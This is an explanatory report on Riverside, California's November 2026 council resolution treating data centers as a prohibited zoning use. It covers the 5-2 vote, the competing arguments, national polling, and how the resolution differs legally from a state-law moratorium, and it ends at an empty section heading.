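# Riverside, California's November 2026 prohibition on data centers

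## What the council decided and how it got there

On November 10, 2026, the Riverside City Council voted 5-2 to declare data centers a prohibited land use under the city's zoning code. It did so by resolution, a formal statement of the council's position, without changing the text of the code. City planners had already concluded that the code does not allow data centers, and the council adopted their interpretation. Councilmember Steven Robillard made the motion, and Chuck Conder and Sean Mill voted against it.

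The council chose the resolution over another option it had that evening, a 45-day moratorium on accepting, processing or approving applications. People have since called the result a "pause" or a "moratorium," but the council adopted no moratorium, and no 45-day period is running. Robillard told the council that the halt would last until a city working group on artificial intelligence finishes its work and the council adopts its recommendations.

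The fullest account of the meeting is Taglieri's *Riverside council temporarily prohibits data centers*, a news story that an AI platform called Civilio helped produce. The vote count, the dissenters' names and the remarks from that evening all come from it. *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026), from the regional public broadcaster KVCR News, separately supports the main point. It describes Riverside as reaffirming its existing zoning, in contrast to neighboring Moreno Valley, which had just adopted a moratorium.

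### What a data center is, and how big

A data center is a building, or part of one, whose main purpose is to house computers that store, process or transmit data, including those that run cloud storage and AI systems. This definition has no minimum size, but most people who argue about data centers have large ones in mind. In a February motion on how to regulate data centers, the Los Angeles City Council (2026) called them "large-scale facilities".

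The words "main purpose" separate data centers from other buildings that house servers. A hospital with a room full of servers for its own records has the same machines as a data center, but its main purpose is treating patients. Officials in Fresno, who are preparing their own prohibition, have tried to make the same distinction. As The Business Journal reported, their proposal would let businesses, hospitals and city departments run servers for their own operations, while a company that sold cloud services from part of a warehouse would be operating a data center. Fresno's definition mentions a power demand above 2 megawatts (2 million watts) and a footprint above 20,000 square feet as typical, though smaller facilities would not automatically be exempt. According to The Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook* (2026), San Francisco borrowed a definition with no megawatt threshold from a state bill,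 SB 887, and Oakland wrote a broader one that excludes server rooms incidental to another permitted use.

The most useful local figures on data center size come from Perris, a smaller city in Riverside County, where planner Rafael Garcia briefed the council in June. According to KVCR News' *Perris takes first step toward citywide data center ban* (2026), Garcia said most data centers already in the county occupy less than 40,000 square feet and provide data services to regional businesses. The biggest facilities elsewhere exceed 1.5 million square feet and can draw up to 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 homes. The Riverside Record, a nonprofit news site, reported from the same briefing that planners typically call a data center "large-scale" if it is 250,000 square feet or more, and that the county had none.

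At the small end of the range, Conder told his colleagues on November 10, a data center can be the size of a medium-sized box truck. "Edge" data centers are a middle category, which operators place close to the people who use them. One company, Global Stack, wants to build one on five acres of state-owned fairgrounds near Lake Perris and says that such sites would support emergency services. KVCR News' *Perris planning commission recommends data center ban* (2026) reports that residents urged Perris to try to stop the project, although the city has no jurisdiction over state land. At the same meeting, the planning commissioners asked for a ban aimed at facilities with large electricity and water needs, and the city could exempt small and residential server rooms.

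Riverside's code does not mention data centers, and City Planner Laurel Reimer told the council that her staff consider them prohibited for that reason. This interpretation sets no size threshold, so it covers everything from a box truck to a million-square-foot building. Conder cited small data centers in arguing against the resolution.

### The council, its committees and the zoning code

The Riverside City Council has seven members, who represent numbered wards. Committees of council members do much of the early work on a proposal. They question staff and applicants, tell staff what to draft, and decide what to send to the full council. The two committees relevant to the prohibition are the Economic Development Committee, chaired by Robillard of Ward 3, and the Land Use Committee, made up of Mill, Philip Falcone of Ward 1 and Clarissa Cervantes of Ward 2. The Raincross Gazette's *This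 Week in City Hall* (2025) listed the same three Land Use members a year before the vote.

The smoke shop review is a fair example of how the city usually handles a land use it distrusts. The city stopped issuing new permits and extended that pause through August 2026 while the committee considered options ranging from leaving the rules alone, to requiring minimum distances from schools and parks, to phasing out tobacco sales entirely. Riverside has also used a 45-day freeze against pallet yards, according to the Raincross Gazette headline *City Enacts 45-Day Freeze on Pallet Yards, Citing Fire Risk*. A moratorium was therefore a familiar tool when the council chose a prohibition instead in November.

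A zoning code is the city law that divides land into districts and sets which uses each district allows. Riverside's is Title 19 of the municipal code. In a given district, the code can permit a use by right, permit it conditionally or prohibit it. If a use is permitted by right, an owner who meets the standards can go ahead. A conditional use needs a specific approval, to which the city can attach conditions. Much of this is routine. The City of Riverside's *Summer 2025 Zoning Code Clean Up*, for example, dealt with junk dealers, alcohol licenses and accessory dwelling units, the small second homes that owners add to a lot. Because no city can list every possible use in advance, each needs a rule for unlisted ones. Riverside's planners treat them as prohibited, including in industrial zones.

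Zoning also divided the council in January 2026, when members voted 4-3 to amend the code with stricter requirements for new warehouses. The amendment brought Riverside into line with a state law, Assembly Bill 98, and added rules that residents had asked for, with exemptions for manufacturing and technology developments. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Riverside Council Candidates Talk Policy, Issues At Community Forum* that Conder, Mill and Robillard voted no. Ten months later, Conder and Mill voted against Robillard's motion on data centers.

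### A training program with a data center attached

The events that led to the November vote began with a small and rather vague proposal to build a data center. On June 18, the nonprofit Institute for Veterans & Emerging Technology Skills (iVETS) and its partner StemWorx Inc. presented a two-phase project to the Economic Development Committee. In the first phase, they would find office space in Riverside and train military veterans for high-tech work. In the second, StemWorx would operate a data center in the city, staffed by veterans. The committee advanced the proposal.

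Alan Stanly, who chairs iVETS, described the plan as a "community data center" that would give local people access to AI at consistent rates and expand in steps as local demand grew. He distinguished it from the projects that were drawing protests elsewhere. The Raincross Gazette's *A Citywide Data Center Ban Could be Coming to Riverside* quotes him telling the committee that it was not a 500-megawatt project that would require changes to the grid. He said the training lab would need no more electricity than an ordinary office. He also noted that the memorandum of understanding before the committee was non-binding and committed no city money.

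The size of the planned data center is unknown. Phil Pitchford, a city spokesman, told the Gazette that the proposal never got far enough to establish exactly what its backers had in mind or how much energy it would have needed. Stanly's assurances about scale therefore described intent, and the city had no engineering figures to check them against. Robillard said other companies had expressed interest in placing similar small data centers in Riverside, but he did not name them.

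The memorandum was on the council's agenda for August 11, but city staff removed it before the council could vote. Miranda Evans, the city's community and economic development director, later said staff removed it because of council discussion and comments that came in after the June committee meeting. The Raincross Gazette reported that a week after the removal, Stanly wrote to the Land Use Committee that iVETS would go ahead with only the training, which required no construction, additions to the utility network or land use approvals.

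The council took up the reduced version, a training agreement, two weeks after staff pulled the original. The agreement covers training in fields such as AI, robotics, quantum computing and semiconductors. Robillard moved approval, Conder seconded, and the council approved it 4-0, with three members abstaining. Evans told the members that their vote did not approve any construction, infrastructure or change of land use, and that any later data center proposal from the partnership would have to come back to the council separately.

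Cervantes, Falcone and Luis Hernandez abstained, though they could have voted for job training without much political risk. Cervantes and Falcone gave reasons related to data centers. The Raincross Gazette's *Council Approves Veterans Tech Training Deal with Data Center Piece Scrapped* reports that Cervantes supported the veterans' program but preferred to wait until the council had seen what some of its members were preparing on data centers. Cervantes was also uneasy about how police and other groups use drones and autonomous systems, which the training would cover. Falcone said too many things were happening at once and the timing was bad. Robillard thought the worry about data centers was misplaced and reminded colleagues that the city already runs server rooms in its own buildings.

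### From a draft ban to two alternatives

Falcone was one of the members whose plans Cervantes wanted to see. He had been working on a citywide data center ban, with no deadline, for several months before the iVETS proposal became public. The prospect of an actual project led him to set a target of September 14 for bringing the ban to the Land Use Committee. In August he told the Gazette that the ban had become urgent, citing the city's limited power, water and land.

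Robillard disagreed with the approach. He told the Gazette that he generally preferred "identifying and mitigating specific impacts rather than defaulting to outright bans", and said the training phase had been split off deliberately to give the city time to understand the concerns about larger data centers. By late August, Falcone was pursuing a rule and Robillard a study, and within a month each had a body working on the question.

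On September 14 the Land Use Committee directed staff to draft a moratorium, during which staff would research possible regulations for the council to consider. This was milder than Falcone's original idea of a ban, which could have been permanent. The next day the full council created the AI working group that Robillard had proposed, a temporary three-member committee that includes Robillard. According to Urbano (2026) in *Data Centers*, a daily digest of local regulation, the group will study artificial intelligence and draft policy recommendations for the whole city, including on data center regulation and the resources that AI consumes. Robillard argued that Riverside should prepare in advance for the effects of AI on government, business and daily life. The council gave the group a term "not to exceed 13 months", which runs out in mid-October 2027 if counted from the group's creation.

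The Land Use Committee had told staff to research data center rules during a moratorium, but the council had just assigned the same subject to a different group, with more than a year to consider it. Staff went back to the committee and asked how to proceed.

The committee answered at a special meeting on October 13. The reporter Hernandez (2026), in *Riverside Committee Sends 2 Data Center Policy Proposals To Council For Review*, set out the two alternatives that it told staff to bring to the full council on November 10:

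- an urgency ordinance, a law that takes effect at once, with a 45-day moratorium that the council could extend to a total of two years;
- a resolution that the city would not entertain data center proposals for now, on the ground that the existing code already rules them out.

The committee preferred the moratorium and offered the resolution as a fallback in case the council declined it. Cervantes described the resolution as "essentially enshrining what staff has shared with us". Neither was the permanent ban that Falcone had been drafting, but he seemed content to wait for one. He said the working group should have its 13 months, provided that no data center moved forward in the meantime.

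At the same meeting, Reimer told the committee that Riverside had not received any data center applications. The iVETS memorandum had come closest, but by the end of August it no longer included a data center phase. Mill said that the city could not afford large-scale data centers and that it was important to "get out in front of it" before applicants began to line up.

Other cities in the county had also restricted data centers. Lake Elsinore, Palm Springs, Indio and Desert Hot Springs had adopted moratoriums and then extended them, and Coachella had followed its moratorium with a permanent ban. On the day of Riverside's committee meeting, the Perris council voted unanimously to ban data centers throughout the city, making Perris the second city in the county to do so, after Coachella (Ramirez, 2026, *Perris Becomes Second City To Ban Data Centers In Riverside County*). A Perris councilman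 had asked for research in January, the council ordered a draft in June, the planning commission made its recommendation in September and the council voted in October. Riverside's resolution did not require this process because it did not change the city's code.

### The evening of November 10

Until the council met, the main question appeared to be whether it would adopt a moratorium. KVCR News' *11/10 KVCR Midday News* (2026) reported that the council had a busy agenda, with hearings on city fees and "a possible 45-day moratorium on data centers". During a long public comment period, representatives of construction unions spoke against a halt, while residents and the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, spoke in favor.

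Robillard then made the motion for the fallback. This was probably not much of a change in position, even though Robillard had championed the iVETS agreement and been cool toward bans. Robillard had argued that the city had no zoning that allowed data centers and needed to discuss AI and everything connected with it before approving any. The resolution keeps data centers out while that discussion takes place in the working group that Robillard proposed and sits on. Under the committee's first alternative, staff would have researched regulations on their own during a separate halt. A later KVCR News interview with Falcone supports this reading. Falcone, who openly opposes data centers, said the resolution let the city take a more strategic path through the ad hoc committee, and acknowledged that other members felt differently about the subject.

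Conder and Mill voted against the resolution for different reasons. Conder called the prohibition premature and an overreaction, and predicted that data centers will get built whatever the council does. Mill had spoken in October for keeping large data centers out, and said again in November that electrical capacity was his greatest concern. He asked for "defined timelines" for arriving at a clear policy, and a place for labor unions in the policy discussions. Judging by what members said, only Conder objected to the prohibition itself, so the council was less divided over large data centers than the 5-2 vote suggests.

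Mill had a point about timelines. The working group has at most 13 months, but Taglieri reports that Robillard tied the end of the halt to the council's adoption of the group's recommendations, which has no set date. The council could act the week after the group reports or put off a decision. Its membership will have changed by then. Cervantes was already leaving when the council voted, and on November 3 Ward 2 voters had chosen between Gracie Torres and Aram Ayra for the seat. Rich Vandenberg challenged Conder for the Ward 4 seat in the same election.

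On November 17, a week after Riverside's vote, Moreno Valley adopted a 45-day moratorium, an approach Riverside had declined. Its city attorney, Steven Quintanilla, told the council that it would probably have to extend the moratorium while the planning commission considered a permanent ban.

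## The case for keeping data centers out and the case for allowing them

As of mid-October no company had applied to build a data center in Riverside, so speakers on November 10 were arguing about hypothetical projects and could picture buildings of very different sizes. Conder talked about one the size of a truck. The plan that led nearby Coachella to ban data centers was for six on about 450 acres, according to KVCR's *Coachella extends data center moratorium as city moves toward possible ban* (2026).

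The public comment was long and, by Taglieri's account, sharply divided. Building trades unions, which represent workers such as electricians and pipefitters, argued that a pause would send construction jobs to neighboring cities. Residents and the Sierra Club supported a halt to protect the city's water and electricity and people's quality of life. The Sierra Club is the only group Taglieri names, and he does not say how many people spoke on each side.

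Still, organized opposition to halting data centers seems to have been stronger in Riverside than at some other hearings in the region. KVCR News reported that close to 30 people spoke in favor of Perris's ban when the city considered it in June. Dozens of people addressed the San Diego council in October, and KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes them as nearly unanimous against data centers.

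### Keeping data centers out

Falcone argues from scarce resources and from his view of what kind of city Riverside should be. He told The Raincross Gazette in August that Riverside depends on a single link to the statewide grid and that hot summer days already strain its electricity supply. He doubted that the city could also serve a data center. He also cited noise, limited water, and the amount of land that data centers occupy. Better infrastructure could address some of these concerns. For example, a second grid connection would help with electricity, and a different cooling system might help with water.

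It would not address Falcone's other objection, that his vision for Riverside is "not compatible with how data centers exist and operate". This is a judgment about land use, of a kind cities make routinely. A data center on a large industrial parcel takes land that a manufacturer could use, and the council may prefer the manufacturer even if the data center would do no measurable harm. According to Taglieri, city staff also identified pressure on large industrial parcels as one of four threats from data centers, along with concentrated energy demand, noise and air pollution, and water consumption.

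Taglieri only summarizes the residents' case, but people in nearby cities have made similar arguments at more length. Tiernan Riggs, a Perris resident, told the city council there that data centers raise electric bills, lower water quality and can push residents out. The point about bills is separate from Falcone's worry about supply, because a utility could have enough power for a data center and still pass some of the cost of serving it on to households.

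Many opponents also argue that a city should act before it receives an application. On October 6, Elizabeth Humphreys, a Coachella Valley resident who founded the group Not In My Valley, asked the Riverside County supervisors for a moratorium, followed by a permanent ban, on "hyperscale" data centers (the largest kind) in the parts of the county outside any city. Ramirez (2026) reported in *Community Group Calls On Supervisors To Ban Data Centers Countywide* that Humphreys urged the county to settle its policy before it had to decide on an active project. She brought a printed petition, which had nearly 9,500 signatures by the end of that week. In Moreno Valley, Councilwoman Cheylynda Barnard said that the time to address data centers "is not when a developer shows up".

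Coachella's experience is a reasonable answer to Conder's complaint that Riverside's prohibition was premature. Coachella had signed an agreement with a developer, Stronghold Power Systems, before many residents knew about the plan. Residents packed the council chambers in May, and in June the city paused data centers and voted to cancel the agreement. County Supervisor V. Manuel Perez withdrew his support for the project. A city that sets its policy first can avoid a reversal like that, and developers learn whether they can build before they spend money.

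Episodes like Coachella's have also made residents doubt that officials would review a project fairly. KVCR's *Data centers face backlash across California* quotes Stephanie Ambriz, who helped organize the opposition there, saying that few people in the community knew of the plans. Information about the facilities can also be hard to get. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state bill that would have required data centers to disclose their water use, saying its economic impact was unclear. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had lobbied against the bill and said it could have exposed trade secrets. Officials need this kind of information to judge projects one at a time, so residents who expect companies to withhold it have a reason to prefer a flat prohibition.

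Some people also object to AI itself. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* describes worries that AI will take jobs and that large technology companies have too much power, and argues that this mistrust feeds local resistance. Quieter fans or a better cooling system would do little to address these objections.

### Pausing until there is a policy

Robillard voted with Falcone in November, but for a different reason. In August he had preferred mitigating specific impacts to outright bans, and he was not very worried about electricity, telling The Raincross Gazette that the city's electric capacity was set to double by 2029. Later that month he assured colleagues that the veterans' training agreement was "not opening the door to anything that's scary". By November he said it made no sense to approve a data center until the city had discussed AI and its related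 uses.

These views are compatible if mitigation requires rules. Before planners can attach useful conditions to a data center, someone has to decide how much noise is acceptable at the property line, how much water the building may use, and who pays for a new substation. Riverside had made no such decisions for data centers, and its utility had no specific policy on them. David Garcia, the manager of Riverside Public Utilities, told the Gazette that the utility checks whether it has the capacity to serve any proposed project. Even if the power is available, the council would still have to decide whether a data center is a good use of it.

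Under Robillard's position, the working group could therefore recommend standards and the council could then allow some data centers. Falcone would presumably dislike that outcome, but the resolution postpones the disagreement.

Cervantes also cared about the order of decisions, which was one reason she abstained on the training agreement in August. In her quoted remarks, she did not say whether data centers might eventually belong in Riverside. Luis Hernandez, who had also abstained in August, voted for the resolution, but Taglieri quotes no explanation from him.

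Many California cities have taken a similar middle position. KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers* (2026) reported that in the week of Riverside's vote, Oakland extended its moratorium to October 2027 and Fairfield adopted a new 45-day one. San Jose's mayor and four council members proposed a pause, and a San Francisco committee was preparing to vote on extending the city's moratorium by ten and a half months. KALW said these cities wanted proper regulations in place and were not necessarily banning data centers.

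The obvious objection, stated in the title of the Brookings article, is that a pause is no substitute for oversight. Holding off applications gives a city time to write rules, but the city still has to write them. If Riverside's working group produces nothing the council can adopt, Robillard's temporary halt will have the same effect as the ban he said he did not favor.

### Judging each project separately

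Conder wanted the council to keep its options open, and he was right that some data centers are small. His point matters because the prohibition has no size threshold and most data centers already in Riverside County are fairly small. The power and water demands of a million-square-foot campus are a weak reason to ban a truck-sized unit. But his opponents had reason to expect large proposals too, since some recent ones in Southern California have been enormous. San Diego adopted its moratorium after a proposal for a 400-megawatt data center on Navy land, which KPBS reported would have been the largest in the state.

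He also argued that developers can reduce the harm by using closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid, and by generating power on site. If those measures work, a city could make them conditions of approval. Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told KVCR that some developers are better than others at sustainability and at keeping their commitments, and that some communities may decide they can absorb part of the impact. Under a flat prohibition, a careful developer has no way to show that its project is better.

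Conder's prediction that data centers will be built regardless is less persuasive on its own, because companies could build plenty of them without Riverside providing the land. The prediction matters more when combined with the unions' argument. If a data center goes up just across the city line, Riverside may get some of the traffic and air pollution without the tax revenue or much say over the design.

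The unions' argument on November 10 was about where the work would go. Cherie Cabral of the California Labor Management Trust, which KVCR describes as representing construction workers statewide, has made a fuller case for labor in the same county. In July she told the Coachella council to weigh the economic benefits of individual projects and assess each on its merits. The Riverside Record also quotes her asking a city council for regulation instead of a moratorium, because a moratorium "effectively says that no facility has merit". Cabral lives in the Bay Area and was not speaking for the unions in Riverside, but her position is close to Conder's.

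The potential gains for construction workers are clearest in northern Virginia, where companies have built hundreds of data centers. Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, visited a training center run by Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers. The local's members were doing close to half of their work at data centers. Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice who earned $43 an hour before overtime, had just gone up to 60 hours a week and was saving for a home. Don Slaiman, the local's political coordinator, saw a chance for blue-collar workers to get "another crack at getting into the middle class" after years of campaigns to save union jobs.

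Slaiman tells local councils that other residents benefit as well. In Loudoun County, a tax on the servers and equipment inside data centers has helped pay for schools, libraries and recreation centers, and for a property tax cut. He also points to newer designs that save water and energy. This evidence comes from a place with an unusually large cluster of data centers, so it is a better guide to what the industry can do for a region than to what one project would do for Riverside. But it explains why a union would spend an evening opposing a pause when no project was pending. Its members have seen, or heard about, years of steady work elsewhere, and they do not want the city to rule that out in advance.

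### How Mill could oppose both large data centers and the resolution

Mill's position is the least clear of any member's. In October he wanted to keep large-scale data centers out of Riverside, but four weeks later he voted against a resolution that kept them out. Electricity was still his greatest concern. Taglieri reports that Mill pointed to the city's single grid connection, which Riverside will rely on until it finishes a planned second link, the Riverside Transmission Reliability Project.

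One explanation is that Mill objected to the form of the prohibition. The resolution had no end date, whereas the moratorium his own committee preferred could have lasted at most two years, which was closer to the "defined timelines" he asked for. His October remark was also about large-scale facilities, but the resolution covered facilities of every size.

A no vote also carried little risk of letting a data center in, because city planners would presumably have kept to their reading of the code if the resolution had failed. Mill could therefore object to the process while data centers remained barred in practice.

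He also wanted labor unions involved in writing the policy. The unions may have persuaded him during public comment, or he may have already held this view; he did not mention labor in his quoted remarks from October. Asking for a union role is compatible with keeping large projects out for now, since it mainly affects who helps decide what the city allows later and on what terms.

San Diego did something fairly close to what Mill requested. Its council adopted a 45-day moratorium on October 27 and gave staff 180 days to bring back preliminary recommendations, with advice from experts in technology, utilities, water, land use, housing and community advocacy. Councilman Sean Elo-Rivera added terms to guide the eventual rules. According to KPBS, these included project labor agreements, under which developers would use union labor for construction, as well as clean energy, minimum distances from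 schools and parks, and no costs for residents. If Mill wanted something like this, his two positions are consistent, since San Diego halted data centers, set a deadline and protected union work in the same vote.

### What polls and the Monterey Park vote can show

National polling suggests that more of the public agrees with the residents who spoke for a halt than with the unions. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for the polling company Gallup that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center and 27% favored one. Strong opponents made up 48% of respondents, and strong supporters 7%. Gallup surveyed people from March 2 to 18, 2026, and asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence".

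The level of opposition varies considerably between polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found 49% opposed in a survey that also ended in March, 22 points below Gallup's figure, and 61% opposed in June and July. Gallup's question mentioned artificial intelligence, which may account for some of the March gap. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,007 adults in August for ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Seb Wride of Public First said that opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general as well as water and energy use.

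Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found that Americans viewed data centers more negatively than positively on the environment and home energy costs, but more favorably on local jobs and tax revenue. The Riverside hearing divided along roughly the same lines. People can agree with the unions about jobs and still not want a data center nearby. In a later Pew survey, which KALW cited, 60% of Americans said they would not be comfortable with one opening in their area.

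The polls used national samples, and Riverside could differ, but it would have to differ a lot from Gallup's result for a majority of its residents to want an AI data center nearby. The polls are less useful for choosing between the policies before the council. Gallup did not specify the building's size or ask whether a city should prohibit data centers, pause them or review them one by one. Someone who told Gallup they opposed a local data center might be satisfied with Conder's approach if they trusted the city to reject bad projects.

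In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, just east of Los Angeles, approved Measure NDC, a citywide ban on data centers, by 10,321 to 1,362, or 88%. The ban is part of the city's General Plan, and only another public vote can remove it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Supporters said it would protect air, drinking water and public health, and prevent effects on electricity and water rates.

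The voters had a particular project in mind. Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026) describes a 247,000-square-foot data center with its own substation, 24 diesel backup generators and a peak demand of nearly 50 megawatts. Yun Wang, who lives about a mile from the site, told KVCR that many residents learned of the plans only a year later, when the city was about to approve the environmental report. He went door to door to campaign against the project, and a growing coalition held teach-ins. He said the developer, HMC StratCap, did not engage with the community until people protested.

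Monterey Park's result is good evidence that a large, specific proposal can unite a Southern California city against data centers, even when its officials were receptive at first. It is weaker evidence about Riverside, which had no application and no comparable campaign. Monterey Park's ballot also offered only a ban or no ban. Riverside voters might oppose a 50-megawatt project just as strongly but still accept a small one, or prefer Robillard's temporary halt to a permanent rule.

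### The disputes behind the positions

Electricity matters to almost everyone involved, but they disagree about how long the shortage will last. If capacity doubles by 2029, as Robillard said it would, and the second grid connection opens, Mill's greatest concern would become much less pressing. Falcone would lose one of his arguments but would still object to data centers themselves.

The dispute over water, noise, air pollution and industrial land is about whether conditions on a project can control the harm. Conder's approach depends on whether equipment such as closed-loop cooling works well enough and whether the city can check that it does. The unions' case depends on how much work a data center would bring, and on whether a developer turned away from Riverside could build in a neighboring city, given how many of them have adopted their own restrictions. Robillard's compromise and Mill's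 complaint about timelines also involve a legal question about how firmly, and for how long, a resolution that leaves the zoning code unchanged can keep data centers out.

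## What the prohibition does in law

The council considered a moratorium and a resolution on November 10, either of which would have kept data centers out of Riverside for the time being. The moratorium would have been a new law, adopted under a state statute that imposes strict conditions and a time limit. The resolution relies on an existing zoning rule that has no time limit but has an exception.

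### What a moratorium would have required

California Government Code section 65858 lets a city impose an immediate moratorium on a land use while it studies permanent rules, without the hearings that a zoning change normally requires. The moratorium needs a four-fifths vote of the council, which in Riverside means six of the seven members. The 5-2 vote on the resolution would have been one vote short.

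If Mill had supported the moratorium because of its time limit, it might still have passed 6-1. But the supporters could not have lost another vote, and each extension would also have needed six votes.

Riverside is a charter city, which means it has its own local constitution and more freedom than most California cities to run its own affairs. Charter cities are exempt from much of the state's zoning law, but the four-fifths rule still applies to Riverside because section 65858 covers any city, "including a charter city". Riverside might be able to argue that its charter lets it adopt some other kind of emergency halt with fewer votes. However, the option Hernandez described, 45 days with extensions up to a total of two years, matches the state statute.

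The council would also have had to justify the halt by making the findings that section 65858 requires. According to a City of Coachella document, a council must find that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat. The city must also be studying new rules, or intend to study them within a reasonable time.

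Riverside's staff had identified threats from data centers, so the council had support for the first finding. The second would have been harder to support because, if the code already prohibits data centers, as staff believe, the city has no permits to approve and an emergency ban on approving them seems unnecessary. The best answer is probably that the code gives a city official some discretion over unlisted uses, so an approval was possible.

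The council had no such difficulty with pallet yards, which store wooden shipping pallets. Earlier in 2026 it voted unanimously to halt new and expanded yards for 45 days, effective immediately. Riverside's code treated the yards as ordinary outdoor storage, so companies could open them legally until the council acted. The danger was also well documented. According to The Raincross Gazette, the fire department had responded to 29 incidents at pallet yards since January 2025, and a fire in March hospitalized three firefighters. Inspectors had found stacks 20 to 30 feet high, and the city had issued 36 violation notices to 11 businesses since 2023.

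When the council acted, its planners already considered data centers an illegal use, and the use had not yet caused any harm in the city. An urgency ordinance was therefore much less suited to data centers than to the pallet yards.

### The calendar Riverside avoided

If the council had adopted a moratorium on November 10 and extended it as far as the law allows, the schedule would have looked like this:

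| Step under section 65858 | Date | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Council adopts the moratorium | November 10, 2026 | 6 |
| City must report in writing on what it has done about the problem | December 15, 2026 | None |
| First 45 days end | December 25, 2026 | None |
| First extension, of 10 months and 15 days, ends | About November 9, 2027 | 6 |
| Second extension, of one year, ends | About November 9, 2028 | 6 |

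Coachella took this route in July, when its council voted unanimously for the extension of 10 months and 15 days, KVCR reported. The statute also lets a city extend the halt once, for 22 months and 15 days, if the city gave notice and held a public hearing before adopting the first 45 days. Palm Springs unanimously approved an extension of that length this fall (Ramirez, 2026, *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years*).

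If Riverside's AI working group takes its full 13 months, it will finish in mid-October 2027, less than four weeks before the first of the two shorter extensions would have expired. Under the City of Riverside's *Land Use Development Permit Requirements/Procedures*, a zoning ordinance takes effect 30 days after the council adopts it. Even if the council had adopted new rules on the day the group reported, the rules would have taken effect after the extension expired, and the city would have needed six votes to extend the prohibition for another year. Palm Springs's longer extension would have avoided this problem.

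Riverside can still adopt a moratorium later. Under Section 65858, a city cannot start a new moratorium over the same circumstances after the first has expired, so it needs permanent rules ready by the time its two years run out. Riverside has not used any of that time on data centers. If an applicant finds a weakness in the resolution, or the working group needs longer than expected, the council could adopt a moratorium by urgency ordinance with six votes.

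### What the resolution relies on

Taglieri describes the resolution as "memorializing," or putting on record, the city's existing interpretation of its zoning ordinance. The prohibition itself comes from section 19.150.020 of Title 19, which the council last amended in the City of Riverside's *Ordinance No. 7630* (2023). The section refers to tables of permitted uses, and uses "not listed in tables are prohibited unless" the community and economic development director or a designee finds the use "similar and no more detrimental than a listed permitted or conditional use."

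Reimer therefore accurately described the first half of the rule to the council. The second half lets the current director, Miranda Evans, make an exception.

The City of Riverside's *Base Zones and Related Use and Development Provisions* lists 23 uses that are banned in every industrial zone, including soap manufacture, fat rendering and explosives storage. The director cannot use the exception to approve any of these by finding that it resembles a permitted use. Data centers are not among the 23, so the director could, at least on paper, approve one this way.

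The same list ends with a catchall that lets the director add other uses by written decision if they would harm the public through noise, smoke, vibration or similar causes. So Evans could rule data centers out of industrial zones more firmly than the council did, although a later director could presumably withdraw the decision.

The resolution probably did not take away the director's power to make exceptions. Removing that power would change the code, which can be done only by ordinance, after public hearings before the planning commission and the council. KVCR News reported that Moreno Valley's city attorney made the same point about a permanent ban there. If Riverside later claimed that the resolution had removed the power, an applicant could argue that the council had amended the code without the required hearings.

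The resolution still matters a great deal in practice. Before November 10, the prohibition was the planning staff's opinion, and a developer could hope the council disagreed. Five council members have now voted publicly to endorse it, so Evans would need a strong reason to find that a data center qualifies for an exception.

### Why people call it a moratorium

Some of the confusion comes from the news coverage. Taglieri uses "moratorium" when paraphrasing Robillard's motion to adopt the resolution. Hernandez had earlier described both the committee's options as ways to pause the acceptance, processing or approval of applications. In everyday English, any temporary halt is a moratorium, whatever its legal form.

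In law, the council did not adopt one, and five votes would not have been enough to do so under section 65858.

The difference affects how the halt ends. A moratorium expires unless the council extends it, so members who want to keep data centers out need six votes for each extension. The resolution's prohibition stays in force until the council lifts it, so members who want to allow data centers have to act. Robillard described the halt as ending when the council adopts the working group's recommendations. That is a sensible political commitment, but the zoning rule will not lapse when that happens.

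Data centers will remain an unlisted use until the council amends the code. If the group recommends allowing some of them, the city will still have to hold the hearings, pass an ordinance and wait 30 days.

### Whether a data center could qualify for an exception

A data center can be approved under a city code that does not mention data centers. In Gilroy, a city south of San Jose, staff classify them as "data processing establishments", a broader category that the code does include. According to the Gilroy Dispatch, the city's community development director approved an Amazon Web Services data center in 2025, and the rules did not require the planning commission or the council to review it.

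Residents objected once construction began. On September 14, 2026, the Gilroy council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium under section 65858. The moratorium does not affect the data center already under construction, but staff said the city would probably reject any formal application for a second, which Amazon had begun to discuss.

An applicant in Riverside could not copy this directly, because the City of Riverside's *Definitions*, the part of Title 19 that explains its terms, has no entry for a data center or for data processing. The applicant would instead have to argue that a data center is similar enough to a use on the permitted list.

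A data center might plausibly fit a few of the other uses in the city's zoning code. The Business and Manufacturing Park zone is meant for low-impact uses such as research laboratories, offices, small warehouses and light manufacturing. A small data center has something in common with each of these, since it is a quiet-looking building full of equipment and has few visitors. The General Industrial zone also allows uses that "demonstrate clean energy practices", and the code defines a clean energy use broadly, as a business that uses sustainable resources and builds environmental principles into its decisions. A company that ran its servers on solar power and batteries could try to meet that definition.

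Under any of these arguments, the data center would also have to pass the second part of the test by being no more detrimental than the use it resembles. Given the threats that staff identified, it would be hard to show that a large data center was no worse than an office. It would be much easier to show this for the truck-sized unit that Conder described. The prohibition has no size threshold, but the exception could work somewhat like one if the director were willing to use it.

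The code also lets the city consider, at the director's discretion, a conditional use permit for "special facilities" that are similar to other uses in a zone and no more harmful. The planning commission would have to hold a public hearing and approve the permit by two-thirds of the members present and voting.

Several neighborhoods also have their own specific plans, which list the uses allowed there. For downtown and the Northside, the 2023 ordinance prohibits uses that the plan lists as prohibited or that state or federal law forbids, but it does not repeat the sentence about unlisted uses. An applicant might argue that a use is not prohibited there merely because it is unlisted. The city could answer that the plans already list everything they permit, and that the general zoning code fills any gaps. The city probably has the better argument, but an explicit ban would settle the question.

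### Who would decide, and how an applicant could appeal

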